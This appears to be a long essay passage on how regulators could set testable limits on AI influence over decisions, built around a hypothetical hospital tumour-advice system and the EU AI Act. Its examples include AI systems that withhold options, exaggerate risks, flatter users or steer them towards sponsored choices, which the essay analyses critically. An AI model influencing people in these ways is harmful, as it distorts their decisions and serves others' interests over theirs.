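Suppose the man chooses monitoring and still wants his two years of travel. The developers of the hospital's AI system built it to keep patients close to the clinic, so it never mentions that he could have his tests abroad, and it plays up the danger of missing one. As a result, he gives up a trip that had mattered to him for years, but Article 5(1)(a) would almost certainly not apply, because he stays healthy and loses no money.

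The Commission accepts this consequence in its example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. It considers the chatbot outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. In the example, the Commission does not say whether the users agreed to this. If they had not, the chatbot would violate Laitinen and Sahlgren's norm that a system should use only nudges it can openly declare, even if many people gave up smoking.

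Other European laws fill part of this gap. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, but it covers only commercial dealings, and giving up a trip on a hospital's advice is not obviously a commercial dealing. The Digital Services Act's ban on designs that deceive or manipulate users applies to online platforms, not to a hospital's system. The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to do so fairly, which might help the man if he ever learned what had happened. Its Article 22 also refers to a "significant effect", which is broader than significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's example is automated profiling for political campaigns, which could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

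The ban is even harder to apply to gradual changes of opinion. The Commission mentions the formation of opinions and beliefs, but the ban applies only if a distorted decision causes harm or is likely to. A writing assistant that shifted a million people's views on the death penalty by half a point might never meet that condition for any of them. The AI Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The European think tank interface argues in its *Position Statement* that disclosure is a useful first step but does not protect people sufficiently against biased writing assistants and similar influences. The experiment in which warnings failed to protect writers supports that view.

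People can lose skills or come to defer to an AI system by habit without being manipulated. If a doctor stops reading scans carefully because the system is usually right, no one has deceived her, and Article 5 does not protect her or her patients. Article 14 will require that she can remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no standard for how well she must still read a scan without help.

There are good reasons for the harm threshold. If the law banned every influence that people fail to notice, a music service that picks songs to suit its listeners' moods could face a fine of up to €35 million, even though the Commission considers such a service harmless. Authorities would also have to investigate millions of trivial cases. These are reasons to avoid heavy penalties for minor manipulation, but they don't justify leaving it without any remedy. Instead of fining the hospital, a regulator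 could order it to tell its patients about tests abroad, and the man would not have to prove that staying at home had made him ill.

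## How can a limit be stated so that it can be tested?

A testable limit needs something that an inspector can observe and a result that would count as a breach. If a regulator ordered a hospital to tell its patients that they could have their tests abroad, an inspector could ask the hospital's AI system about travel and check whether the answer mentioned that option. An order to "respect patients' autonomy" would give the inspector nothing definite to look for.

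Limits on AI influence can take at least five forms. They can forbid certain means of influence, cap the size of the effect, protect an ability people should keep, reserve some decisions for people, or give people procedural rights. The sample rules below are invented for the tumour system.

| Form | Sample rule | How to check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden means | Never describe how cancers spread without saying how rarely tumours like the patient's do | Read a random sample of conversations, or have testers pose as patients | Methods that nobody thought to forbid |
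| Cap on effect | On average, patients may move no more than halfway from their first inclination to the system's advice | Ask patients for their inclination before and after | Whether they moved for good reasons |
| Protected ability | Patients who have used the system must be able to explain the main risks of both treatments | Question them, and compare them with patients who saw only a doctor | Fear that leaves understanding intact |
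| Reserved decisions | Nobody may prepare a referral until the patient has told his doctor which treatment he wants | Compare the times in the hospital's records | Whatever shaped his choice before he announced it |
| Procedural rights | Patients can get reasons for a recommendation, have a doctor review it, and stop using the system without losing care | Make test requests, and compare waiting times for patients who opt out | Patients who never find out that they have a reason to complain |

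An inspector can check a rule against certain means of influence by reading the conversations, without having to work out what each patient would otherwise have chosen. Such a rule is hard to word, though. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a message was "alarming", but they would probably agree about whether it included a figure. However, a rule that requires a figure is easier to get around, since the system could give the figure in one dry sentence and then talk about spreading cancers for ten minutes.

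The referral rule is the easiest of the five to check, but it probably protects the man least, because the records would look the same whether the system he used in the evenings was fair or frightening.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

A cap on effect needs a unit. Researchers who study advice often use the *weight of advice*, which Rosbach and colleagues explain as the share of the distance between a person's first judgment and the advice that the person goes on to cover:

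weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the man first rates his inclination to have surgery at 30 out of 100, the system's advice corresponds to a rating of 80, and his final rating is 70. He has moved 40 of the 50 points between his first rating and the system's advice, so the weight is 40/50, or 0.8. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it completely.

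The weight of advice is more informative than a count of how often people end up near the system's answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final answer is close to a model's may have changed their mind a great deal or may have agreed with it from the start. The weight of advice separates those two cases, but it works less well in others.

| Patient | Initial | Advice | Final | Weight |
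|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a new scan that his tumour is growing | 30 | 80 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Believes a false claim that monitoring usually fails | 30 | 80 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Already leaned towards surgery and stays put | 70 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Nearly agreed with the advice beforehand | 78 | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Agreed with it exactly | 80 | 80 | 85 | Undefined |

The man who learned something true and the man who believed a false alarm have the same score. A cap of 0.5 would count both as breaches, and a cap of 0.9 would allow both. No cap can separate the two cases, because the formula doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. An inspector would also have to read the conversations.

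The man who went from 78 to 82 gets a weight of 2 because the advice was so close to his first view that a slight change of mind overshot it. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

A limit on the average weight people give to AI advice would also have to specify in advance how to calculate that average. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a numerical forecast, saw advice and then revised the forecast. For one AI adviser, the average weight was 0.38 when the researchers counted each participant equally and left out rounds where the advice was very close to the first forecast. It was 0.65 when they used a method that gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast.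 A company facing a cap of 0.5 would pass by the first calculation and fail by the second.

It is also unclear where to set the cap. Rosbach and colleagues report that giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, but that people typically give it only about 0.3. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI system's estimates an average weight of 0.54. That system would exceed a cap of 0.5, even though doctors should give more than half the weight to a system that is clearly better than they are. On questions of medical fact, a cap on effect penalises accurate systems when people follow their advice.

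A cap is easier to defend for the part of the decision that depends on the patient's values. If a system is supposed to supply only facts, and men's ratings of how much they would mind incontinence all move towards the same number, something has probably gone wrong, though some men may simply have learned what living with incontinence involves.

The result also depends on when the hospital records the man's first judgment. If it asks for his inclination only on the day before the formal recommendation, after months of evening conversations with the system, he may already be at 70. If he stays there, the measured weight is 0 and misses any effect those conversations had. To include that effect, the hospital would have to ask him before he first used the system.

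Even then, he might have changed his mind over those months because a friend died of cancer. The hospital could allow for this by comparing patients who use the system with similar patients who don't. Asking people how persuasive they found the system can't replace that comparison. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, to another person or to nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. A regulator who relied on people's impressions could therefore find a strong influence where a comparison of their decisions finds none. Chatbots can still affect giving, since they raised donations in the experiment with professional canvassers.

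### Why an override quota fails

A hospital that wants proof its doctors think for themselves might require them to overrule the system in, for example, 20% of cases. This also caps the system's effect, because it limits how often doctors can accept its answer.

Suppose doctors use the system to make 1,000 decisions, each with two options and only one of them correct, and the system is right 90% of the time. If the doctors accept every recommendation, 900 decisions are correct. If they meet the quota by overruling 200 recommendations at random, about 180 of those will have been right. The doctors therefore turn about 180 correct decisions into mistakes and fix about 20, which leaves about 900 − 180 + 20 = 740 correct.

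Doctors don't overrule at random, but the quota also does harm when they are very good at spotting the system's mistakes. A doctor who spotted all 100 mistakes could get every decision right by overruling only those. To reach 200, she would also have to overrule 100 correct recommendations, which would leave her with 900 correct decisions, the same number as the system alone.

The override rate is a poor measure even if nobody sets a target for it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance and under-reliance. A hospital could test for both without putting patients at risk by giving doctors 50 old cases with known outcomes and planting wrong recommendations in ten of them. Two doctors who each overruled ten recommendations would have the same override rate, but one might have caught every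 planted mistake and the other none.

A test can measure how often doctors drop a correct answer for a wrong one suggested by AI. Pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues did this at a rate of 7%, and the researchers cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. A hospital could set a limit on that rate, provided it tested its own doctors under normal working conditions. The test works for questions like how fast a tumour is growing, but not for the choice between surgery and monitoring, where the right answer depends on the patient.

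### Testing abilities and trying out rights

A rule that protects an ability has to name it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a well-known model of decision-making capacity with four parts: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what they mean for oneself, and reasoning consistently. A nurse could ask the man which treatment he wants, what the main risks are, how they would affect his own life, and how his choice follows from what he cares about. A hospital could ask patients who had only seen a doctor the same questions, because an ordinary consultation may also leave gaps.

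For a doctor, the protected ability might be reading scans. The hospital could test this every few months with the system switched off, which is one of the few ways to detect a gradual loss of skill before it harms anyone.

The man who became more afraid every week would probably pass all four parts, since he reasons quite consistently from his fear to his decision about the operation. The doubt is about where his fear came from, which a test of abilities does not cover.

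The best way to check procedural rights is to use them, because rights that exist formally can be useless in practice. An inspector could ask the system why it recommends surgery and see whether the answer helps a patient disagree with the recommendation. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want explanations that users can respond to, such as by telling the system it has overlooked something they care about. They also want people to be able to opt out and have the system forget them, but note that researchers have not yet agreed on what it means for a trained model to forget someone.

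Rights are weak because people use them only if they suspect a problem, and telling them about a problem may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives its main result in its title. One of its chatbots was instructed to treat whatever the user had done in a personal matter as reasonable and justified. If the result holds for medical chatbots, an inspector who asked patients whether a warning had changed their view of the system could record a success even though the system still influenced them as much as before.

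### Asking people once they know

Reflective endorsement, the idea behind Christman's account of autonomy, can be tested. The hospital would record the man's decision, tell him how the system had influenced him, and let him reconsider without penalty while there was still time. It would do the same with many patients and count how many reversed their decisions. Since some people change their minds whenever they are asked to think again, it would also need a comparison group whose members could reconsider without learning anything new.

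*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes a shopping experiment that came close to this. The researchers asked participants whether they wanted to keep the book they had chosen or take a cash bonus, then told them which books had been sponsored and asked again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in one experimental condition, which could be due to chance, and by 3.2 points in another.

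Nearly everyone may have endorsed their choice, since a book is a small matter and someone steered towards a good novel may be happy to have it. But a test that counted only reversals could pass a system that had steered a great many people towards sponsored books, as some versions did in this experiment.

One reason to expect too few reversals is that people tend to rationalise what they have already chosen. A man who has told his family that he is having the operation may defend the decision more firmly after learning how he came to it. Whoever writes the message telling people how they were influenced can also affect the test's result through its wording. "The system manipulated you" would probably produce more reversals than "the system mentioned spread more often than slow growth", though both could describe the same conversations.

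A more serious flaw is that the man would judge the system's influence by values the system may already have changed, so he could be content with influence that harmed him. The test is therefore least reliable for the people whom the system has changed most.

A hospital could partly avoid this by showing the man examples of how the system talks to patients before he first uses it, and asking which he would accept for himself. His answers would reflect values the system had not yet influenced, and the hospital could later compare them with what the system did. He might predict his own reactions badly, since a healthy man may reject a blunt warning that he is later grateful for. But if his earlier and later answers conflicted, the hospital would at least know which conversations to look at.

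Counting reversals also misses people who are glad of the result but angry about the method, so the hospital should ask about each separately. The test is more useful for detecting unacceptable influence than for ruling it out. If a third of patients changed their minds after learning how the system had talked to them, and hardly anyone in the comparison group did, the hospital would have strong grounds to withdraw the system. It would learn much less if almost nobody changed their mind.

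### Checklists for developers

Several research groups have published frameworks for judging AI influence. Most are lists of things to look for and include no measurements.

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, sort reasons why influence may be wrong into five families: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. By exogeneity they mean that the influence serves someone else's interests over those of the person influenced, or gives one group power over another. They suggest that designers go through the list, write down every example they can find in their own product, and turn each one into something to fix. The developers of the tumour system might write that the patient doesn't know the clinic earns more from surgery (secrecy), that the referral is ready before he has chosen (agency), and that the system guesses how anxious he is from his messages (privacy).

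An entry on the list isn't automatically a violation. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people willingly give up some agency when they follow a recipe. The researchers mostly decline to draw definite lines between ethical and unethical influence. Developers can therefore use SHAPE to find good candidates for forbidden means, but not to determine whether a product passes.

The chapter on influence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists features that affect whether an act of influence is acceptable, including the influencer's intent, how hidden the influence is, who benefits, and what people expect from that kind of relationship. For example, an advertisement is normal in a shop, but the same pitch from an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist may not be.

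Gabriel and colleagues then pair six mechanisms of influence with possible remedies. People may trust an assistant too much because it seems familiar, so a developer could limit how much it remembers about them. They admit that this would make the assistant less useful. In the tumour case, a system that forgot how much the man dreads incontinence would give him worse advice. Another proposal is easier to test. Developers could train a model to tell users when and how it is trying to influence them, and an inspector could then search conversations for attempts that it did not announce. They still think that whether a technique is permissible depends on the context, and their main recommendation is more research.

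Subías-Beltrán and colleagues attach 14 questions to the stages of building and using a machine-learning system, from deciding what it is for, through collecting data and training the model, to using its predictions. One is whether the system makes default decisions for the user. Another is whether its possible outputs are rich enough for the user to see the relevant options. A tumour system that can only output "surgery" or "monitoring" would do badly on the second question because it cannot suggest waiting a month for another test before choosing.

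They also ask whether a system's data depend on its earlier predictions. If the hospital retrained its system every year on patients' choices, choices influenced by the system's past recommendations would be treated as evidence of what patients want. An inspector who looked only at this year's conversations would not notice this.

Subías-Beltrán has since developed a longer version with Irene Unceta. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* describes it as a set of 39 questions, with responsibility shared among managers, business teams, developers and designers. The article also says the framework treats autonomy as a "measurable design property". That is optimistic, because answering the questions is different from measuring autonomy. Two companies could answer all 39 honestly and still disagree about how much influence is too much.

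### What people have tried

The papers that propose SHAPE and the 14 questions report no trials of them. Esade's article does not mention results from any organisation that has used the longer version.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a checklist and a portfolio of practical measures, with human autonomy as one of the headings. Prégent and Grinbaum have tried this approach in pilot training sessions. In a typical three-hour session, groups of up to seven people take a realistic case, identify the ethical problems, match each one to a general requirement such as human oversight, and choose measures to address it. Participants in early pilots had difficulty with the matching. If people struggle with this even in training, an outsider can learn very little from a company's claim to have "considered autonomy".

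Critics say checklists encourage people to tick boxes and assume the job is done. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by keeping their list deliberately incomplete and making participants argue about it. This may well teach people to think harder, but the pilots tested the training, so they don't show whether the systems that participants later build or review treat users any better.

Another tool, the *assurance case*, has a much longer record in engineering. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British offshore industry adopted safety cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to ethics. The main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable in its setting. That claim rests on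 narrower ones about benefit, harm, justice and human autonomy, each of which needs supporting evidence. Porter and colleagues have so far applied the pattern only to an imaginary robot taxi service.

This approach is attractive because it combines the separate measurements in one argument. To support the claim that patients' decisions remain their own, the hospital could cite how well patients explain both treatments, how many planted mistakes its doctors catch, and how many patients reverse their decisions once they know how the system talked to them. A critic could then challenge a specific step, for instance because nobody recorded the patients' inclinations before their first conversation. Porter and colleagues count a system as acceptable only if nobody affected could reasonably object to its use. The hospital would still have to decide how many reversals make an objection reasonable,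 and that number might be different for an operation than for a book.

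## Why does no single threshold fit every decision?

If the acceptable number of reversals differs between an operation and a book, a regulator needs to know what that number depends on. Medical ethicists have argued since the 1980s about the similar question of how much ability a patient needs before doctors must accept his decision. Some writers call this ability capacity and others call it competence.

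### Competence has degrees, but the law needs a yes or no

Patients vary in how well they understand and weigh medical information, but a hospital still has to decide whether a patient is competent or not. This is because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains, nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. Others must honour the patient's choice if he is competent, and otherwise someone else will make it for him.

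A scale doesn't show where to set the threshold. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) argues that how well a patient understands is a matter of fact, but whether he understands well enough is a value judgment. If doctors demanded perfect understanding, hardly anyone could consent to treatment.

Most writers agree that competence depends on the decision. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, note that someone may be competent to make decisions with only immediate consequences but not those with long-term ones. Competence can also change with time and surroundings. A patient whose medicine makes him drowsy may think clearly between doses, and a woman with moderate dementia may cope worse in an unfamiliar room. Doctors therefore no longer rely on general tests, such as counting back from 100 in sevens, to judge whether a patient can make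 a particular treatment decision.

### The risk-relative standard

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1990) gives the best-known defence of a risk-relative standard, under which a patient needs more ability to decide when the decision could do more harm. An English court took the same view in a 1992 judgment, quoted in Berens and Kim's *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (2022): "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." A patient would need far more ability to refuse life support than to choose between two similar antibiotics.

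The main argument for the standard is that doctors assess competence because they care about the patient's welfare as well as the patient's freedom. A society that valued only freedom would honour any choice a patient could express. Since welfare also matters, it seems reasonable for doctors to require more ability when more of it is at risk.

This could make someone competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines a patient called Joe who needs a safe and possibly life-saving operation for an early cancer. Refusing the operation is much riskier than agreeing to it, so Joe might be competent only to agree, even though he needs to understand the same facts either way. If only his agreement counts, it is hard to see what choice he has. Many legal systems do treat adolescents like this, letting them consent to treatment but not always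 letting them refuse it.

Ian Wilks defends the result with the example of a moderately skilled acrobat, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Pugh replies that competence at tightrope walking partly means not getting hurt, whereas people can autonomously choose things that hurt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses the example of a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is equally skilled whether failure would spoil her breakfast or cost her a place at chef school. We might want better odds in the second case to protect her, but the higher stakes don't change how well she cooks.

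### A fixed standard with better evidence

Mark Wicclair objected to treating acceptance and refusal differently, and den Hartogh thinks he was only partly right. Recognising someone's authority to decide means accepting the decision whichever way it goes, so a patient who is not competent to refuse a treatment cannot be competent to accept it. But the danger of one option can still make the whole choice more demanding. Under this version of the risk-relative standard, Joe would have to meet the higher requirement even if he wanted the operation. This seldom comes up, because doctors rarely question the competence of patients who agree with them.

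Wicclair and Joseph DeMarco prefer to keep the standard fixed and, when the risk is high, ask for stronger evidence that the patient meets it. Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on the subject and found that 22 supported a threshold that varies with risk, 12 supported varying only the evidence, and 7 supported neither.

Whether the two views differ in practice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Doctors can wrongly overrule a competent patient, or wrongly leave an incompetent one to harm himself. Call the first cost *A*, the second *H*, and the probability that the patient is competent *p*. If doctors simply weigh the two costs, they should respect his decision when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

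p > H / (A + H)

The table uses invented costs.

| Case | A | H | Required probability of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor decision | 1 | 1 | More than 50% |
| Refusal that risks serious harm | 1 | 9 | More than 90% |
| The same refusal, if overruling it is also a grave wrong | 9 | 9 | More than 50% |

The second row resembles the argument in Douglas (2022), *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. Treatments that doctors offer are usually good for the patient, so wrongly accepting a refusal tends to do more harm than wrongly accepting consent. Doctors may therefore demand more from patients who refuse, even if true competence is the same in both cases.

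Pugh objects that this neglects the other mistake. Forcing an operation on a competent man is a serious wrong, and it too becomes worse as the stakes rise. In the third row, the required probability is back to 50%, but each mistake costs nine times as much as in the first. Raising the bar would prevent one kind of mistake by causing more of the other, while better evidence can reduce both. (Pugh gives respect for autonomous choices priority over welfare, so he would not trade them off as freely as the formula does.)

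Pugh gives the example of Elliot, who has recently moved into a care home, breaks his leg, and tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back. The nurses worry that he is confused and depressed. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, or his daughter might report that he has always said the opposite. Such inquiries take time and can upset patients or make them doubt themselves, so Pugh would reserve the most thorough ones for risky decisions.

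Den Hartogh would give up the threshold altogether. He thinks doctors should openly weigh the patient's abilities, the likely harm, how much the decision matters to the patient's own values, and how invasive it would be to overrule the patient. Making a person wear a moped helmet is a much smaller intrusion than forcing them to take medication. If doctors consider all this and then announce only that the patient is "incompetent", the word hides their paternalism.

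Den Hartogh also challenges defenders of a fixed standard to say what a person's ability must be sufficient for. If self-government were all that mattered, anyone able to choose between options should pass. A higher requirement needs some other justification, and den Hartogh thinks any plausible one will bring in something besides ability. But he accepts that people often misjudge other people's real interests, and that this is the strongest argument for a law that considers only abilities. A doctor allowed to weigh other considerations could easily conclude that they favour the treatment she recommended.

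### What carries over to AI influence

Like competence, AI influence comes in degrees, and somebody has to make a value judgment about how much is too much. Pugh's approach also works well for AI influence. A hospital could review every conversation the tumour system has before an operation but only a small sample of its conversations about diet. It could do this without first deciding whether the limit itself should be stricter for operations.

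In *Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish consent as a person's autonomous authorisation from consent as whatever an institution's rules require. A patient can satisfy all the rules without deciding autonomously. A limit on AI influence could fail in the same way if the hospital complies but the man's choice of surgery is still not his own.

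The comparison breaks down because the two tests have different consequences. If the man fails a test of competence, another person decides for him, but if the system fails a test of acceptable influence, he still decides and its developers have to change the system. So paternalism, the main objection to a risk-relative standard for patients, is a much weaker objection to stricter limits on AI systems in riskier decisions. Stricter limits may still deprive him of useful advice.

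Asymmetry is also less strange in a rule for machines. A regulator could require the system to meet stricter conditions before recommending surgery, which nobody can undo, than before recommending monitoring. The man's "yes" and "no" would still count equally. But the system would recommend surgery less often, and some men who would have been better off with surgery might not get it.

Competence tests are also the wrong tool for this purpose because they mostly assess understanding. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* summarises an influential account by Beauchamp and James Childress, on which an autonomous act must be intentional, based on sufficient understanding, and free from controlling influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a small study by Jacinta Tan and colleagues of ten young women with anorexia, who did about as well as healthy people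 on the standard test. Most of them intended to lose more weight, and they told interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends or life. The test does not assess such values, just as it would not assess the man's fear.

The capacity debate therefore somewhat supports varying the limit with risk. Five other arguments against a single threshold are less about risk.

### Autonomy has no common unit

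A threshold needs a scale, but a person's autonomy in a decision depends on understanding, pressure, the available options and other things that nobody measures in the same unit. Even for competence, den Hartogh can speak of one scale only by presuming that the relevant abilities have a rough common measure.

Suppose the hospital rates two versions of the tumour system out of 10. Version A explains both treatments very clearly but nags, while Version B is rather vague but never nags.

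| | Understanding | Freedom from pressure | Average with equal weights | Average if understanding counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Version B | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

With a pass mark of 7, only B passes if the two ratings have equal weight, and only A passes if understanding counts double. The systems and patients are the same in both cases, so the change in verdict comes entirely from the weights, and the ratings don't show which weights are right.

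A test Raz proposes in *The Morality of Freedom* suggests that A and B are not equally good on a single scale. If two things are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. But if B became slightly clearer, many people would still be unable to say that it was better than A overall.

The best reply is to set a separate minimum for each dimension. A learner driver has to pass both the theory test and the road test, so nobody has to decide how many correct answers offset a driving mistake. If the hospital required at least 5 on both ratings, A would fail for nagging and B would pass. This makes limits possible without a common unit, but it produces a set of thresholds rather than one. It also rules out a system whose explanations are so good that most patients would gladly put up with the nagging.

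### Borderline cases are vague

One reminder to book an appointment is harmless, and no single extra reminder seems enough to turn acceptable prompting into harassment. But if one more never makes the difference, a thousand reminders must be acceptable too, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

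One reminder is obviously different from a thousand, but philosophers disagree about the cases in between. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, so some particular reminder turns prompting into harassment. Many other philosophers find this incredible and think that borderline cases have no hidden answer.

Lawmakers can set a limit before philosophers agree on one. People don't suddenly mature at 18, but a fixed age of majority lets shopkeepers, courts and teenagers know who is legally an adult. It also spares young people an examination of their maturity whenever they want to sign a contract. The rule is unfair to some sensible 17-year-olds, but a case-by-case test would introduce its own mistakes and prejudices. Similarly, a regulator could set a fixed limit of two reminders after a patient has said no.

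A sharp line works for age or the number of reminders because anyone can check a birth certificate or count reminders. A sharp line for fear would be much harder to apply, since no document records how frightened a person is. Age limits also don't support a single threshold, since many countries set different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol.

### There is no neutral baseline

To judge whether an AI system changed a person's choice, we have to estimate what they would have chosen without it. The EU's ban on manipulation depends on this estimate, because it applies only if a technique led people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

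Suppose 40 in 100 men choose surgery after using the tumour system. Among similar men, 55 in 100 choose it after talking to a surgeon and 25 in 100 after reading a leaflet. The system therefore lowers the share who choose surgery by 15 percentage points compared with the surgeon, and raises it by 15 compared with the leaflet. Both shifts would break a rule that allowed at most 10 points, but in opposite directions.

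Neither comparison is neutral. The surgeon may like operating, and whoever wrote the leaflet had to put one of the risks first. Removing all outside influence would not solve this, because the patient would then not know that he had a tumour. The problem will get worse as AI spreads, because fewer patients will have doctors, friends and relatives who have not consulted an AI system.

A baseline can still be useful without being neutral if it fits the complaint. When a patient sues a doctor for failing to mention a risk, courts typically use proper disclosure as the baseline and ask what he, or a reasonable patient, would have done if the doctor had mentioned the risk. A regulator could test an AI system in a similar way by randomly giving some patients the actual system and others a version that describes surgery and the alternative evenly. If 40 in 100 chose surgery with the first and 30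 in 100 with the second, the slant would have led about 10 more patients in every 100 to choose surgery.

People would disagree about what "evenly" means, but they would at least be arguing about a particular text that everyone could read. Choosing a baseline would still express a view of how patients ought to be informed. The right comparison is a version that mentions the risk if the complaint is that the system hid one, and a consultation if the complaint is that the system had replaced conversations with doctors.

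### People differ, and so does the same person

The same message about survival rates may reassure one person and keep another awake. For this reason, *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues against two common ways of regulating chatbots that talk in a warm, human-like way.

One option is to restrict the same responses for everyone. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots have helped isolated people, including students with suicidal thoughts who had nobody else to talk to. A general ban on empathic language would take this help away, and some users might turn to unregulated systems instead.

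Another approach is to give special protection to listed groups, such as children and older adults. Xu and colleagues object that no such list is complete and that the groups overlap. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. People can also become vulnerable within a couple of months, after a diagnosis or a divorce, and later recover. A person who is hard to fool about facts may still be very prone to emotional attachment.

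They propose assessing *vulnerability situations*, which combine the user's condition, the topic, the pattern of the relationship and the setting, such as whether the system remembers past conversations. Belonging to a vulnerable group would raise the starting level of protection but would not alone determine the response. This approach could give the man with the tumour extra protection while he was frightened, even though the EU's list of vulnerable people does not include those who fear cancer.

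A system has to detect a man's fear before it can respond to it, but a clinic that wanted more bookings could use the same ability to choose when to urge him to book. Xu and colleagues want systems to respond to what a conversation reveals without diagnosing or permanently classifying the user. That would limit the records a clinic could misuse later, but not what the system could do during the conversation.

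The strongest reply to the argument from vulnerability is that a single limit on a system's *effect* might apply to everyone, even if the system could say things to a calm man that it should not say to a terrified one. Drink-driving law works similarly. People reach the legal limit after different numbers of drinks, depending on their weight and what they have eaten, but the limit can be the same blood alcohol concentration for everyone. Differences in vulnerability therefore show that the permitted messages should vary, but leave open whether the permitted effect should. However, regulators have no way to measure influence comparable to a breathalyser.

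### Small effects add up

Suppose an AI assistant with 50 million users shifts their choices on some question by 2 percentage points. That changes one million choices, or more if the assistant moved some users in the opposite direction. If it moved 3% one way and 1% the other, the net shift would still be 2 points, but two million people would have chosen differently. In a referendum with 50 million voters, a 2-point shift could turn 49% support into 51%.

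A 10-point cap would allow all this. The effect would also be hard to detect. If about half of people normally choose each option, an experiment needs almost 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual significance level. Many studies of AI influence have far fewer participants.

Doctors and newspapers also influence many people, but they lean in different directions, so their influences partly cancel out. A single system that everybody uses may lean the same way in every conversation.

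Small effects can also add up within one person. If each evening's conversation raised the man's inclination to have surgery by half a point out of 100, 80 evenings would take him from 30 to 70. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that affirm a delusion a little at a time, where the series of replies causes harm even though no single reply looks wrong. This total is right only if the effects last. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of a conversation's effect faded within months, so the true total could be much smaller.

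An assistant that favours one option because a sponsor paid for it does wrong even if the sponsorship makes no difference to most users. It still decides the choice for a million of them, even if nobody can tell which million. A critic can reply that harmless influences do not add up to a wrong, since an accurate weather forecast makes millions of people carry umbrellas and nobody objects. That seems right about the forecast, because it gives everyone a good reason, but a sponsor's payment gives users no good reason to choose the option.

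The more practical reply is to add a limit for large systems. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A regulator could likewise require the biggest AI systems to test for small average shifts, while keeping the limit on individual effects.

### Three different conclusions

People who reject a single threshold may mean that no threshold exists, that nobody can know where it is, or that it varies with context. The first claim contradicts the other two, because a threshold that is unknowable or that varies still exists. The table shows how far each argument supports each claim.

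| Argument | No threshold exists | Nobody can know it | It varies with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (the capacity debate) | Only on den Hartogh's view | No, though it is harder to apply | Yes, unless only the evidence should vary |
| No common unit | For autonomy as a whole, but not for each dimension | No | Yes, if the right weights depend on the decision |
| Vagueness | Yes, if borderline cases have no answer | Yes, if they have a hidden one | No |
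| No neutral baseline | Only if the threshold needs a neutral baseline | Partly, since nobody can observe what one person would otherwise have chosen | Yes, because the right comparison depends on the complaint |
| Differences in vulnerability | No | Partly, since a person's state is often hidden | For messages, but not necessarily for effects |
| Small effects | No | Partly, since small shifts are hard to detect | Yes, with the number of users and the length of use |

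The view that the threshold varies with context has the broadest support, because several independent arguments lead to it. Someone who rejects the risk-relative standard could still accept this view because of scale or because the right baseline changes. The argument that no threshold exists is strong only against the idea of one natural cut-off for autonomy as a whole, and a legislator can set a limit without claiming to have discovered a natural cut-off.

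Not knowing exactly how much AI influence is too much is a reason to set limits cautiously more than a reason to give up on them. Engineers do not know the exact load at which a bridge will collapse, so they post a weight limit well below their best estimate. A regulator could leave a similar margin for AI influence. The drawback of the bridge's margin is that some lorries have to take another route, while a margin for the tumour system could mean that some men never hear a recommendation that would have helped them.

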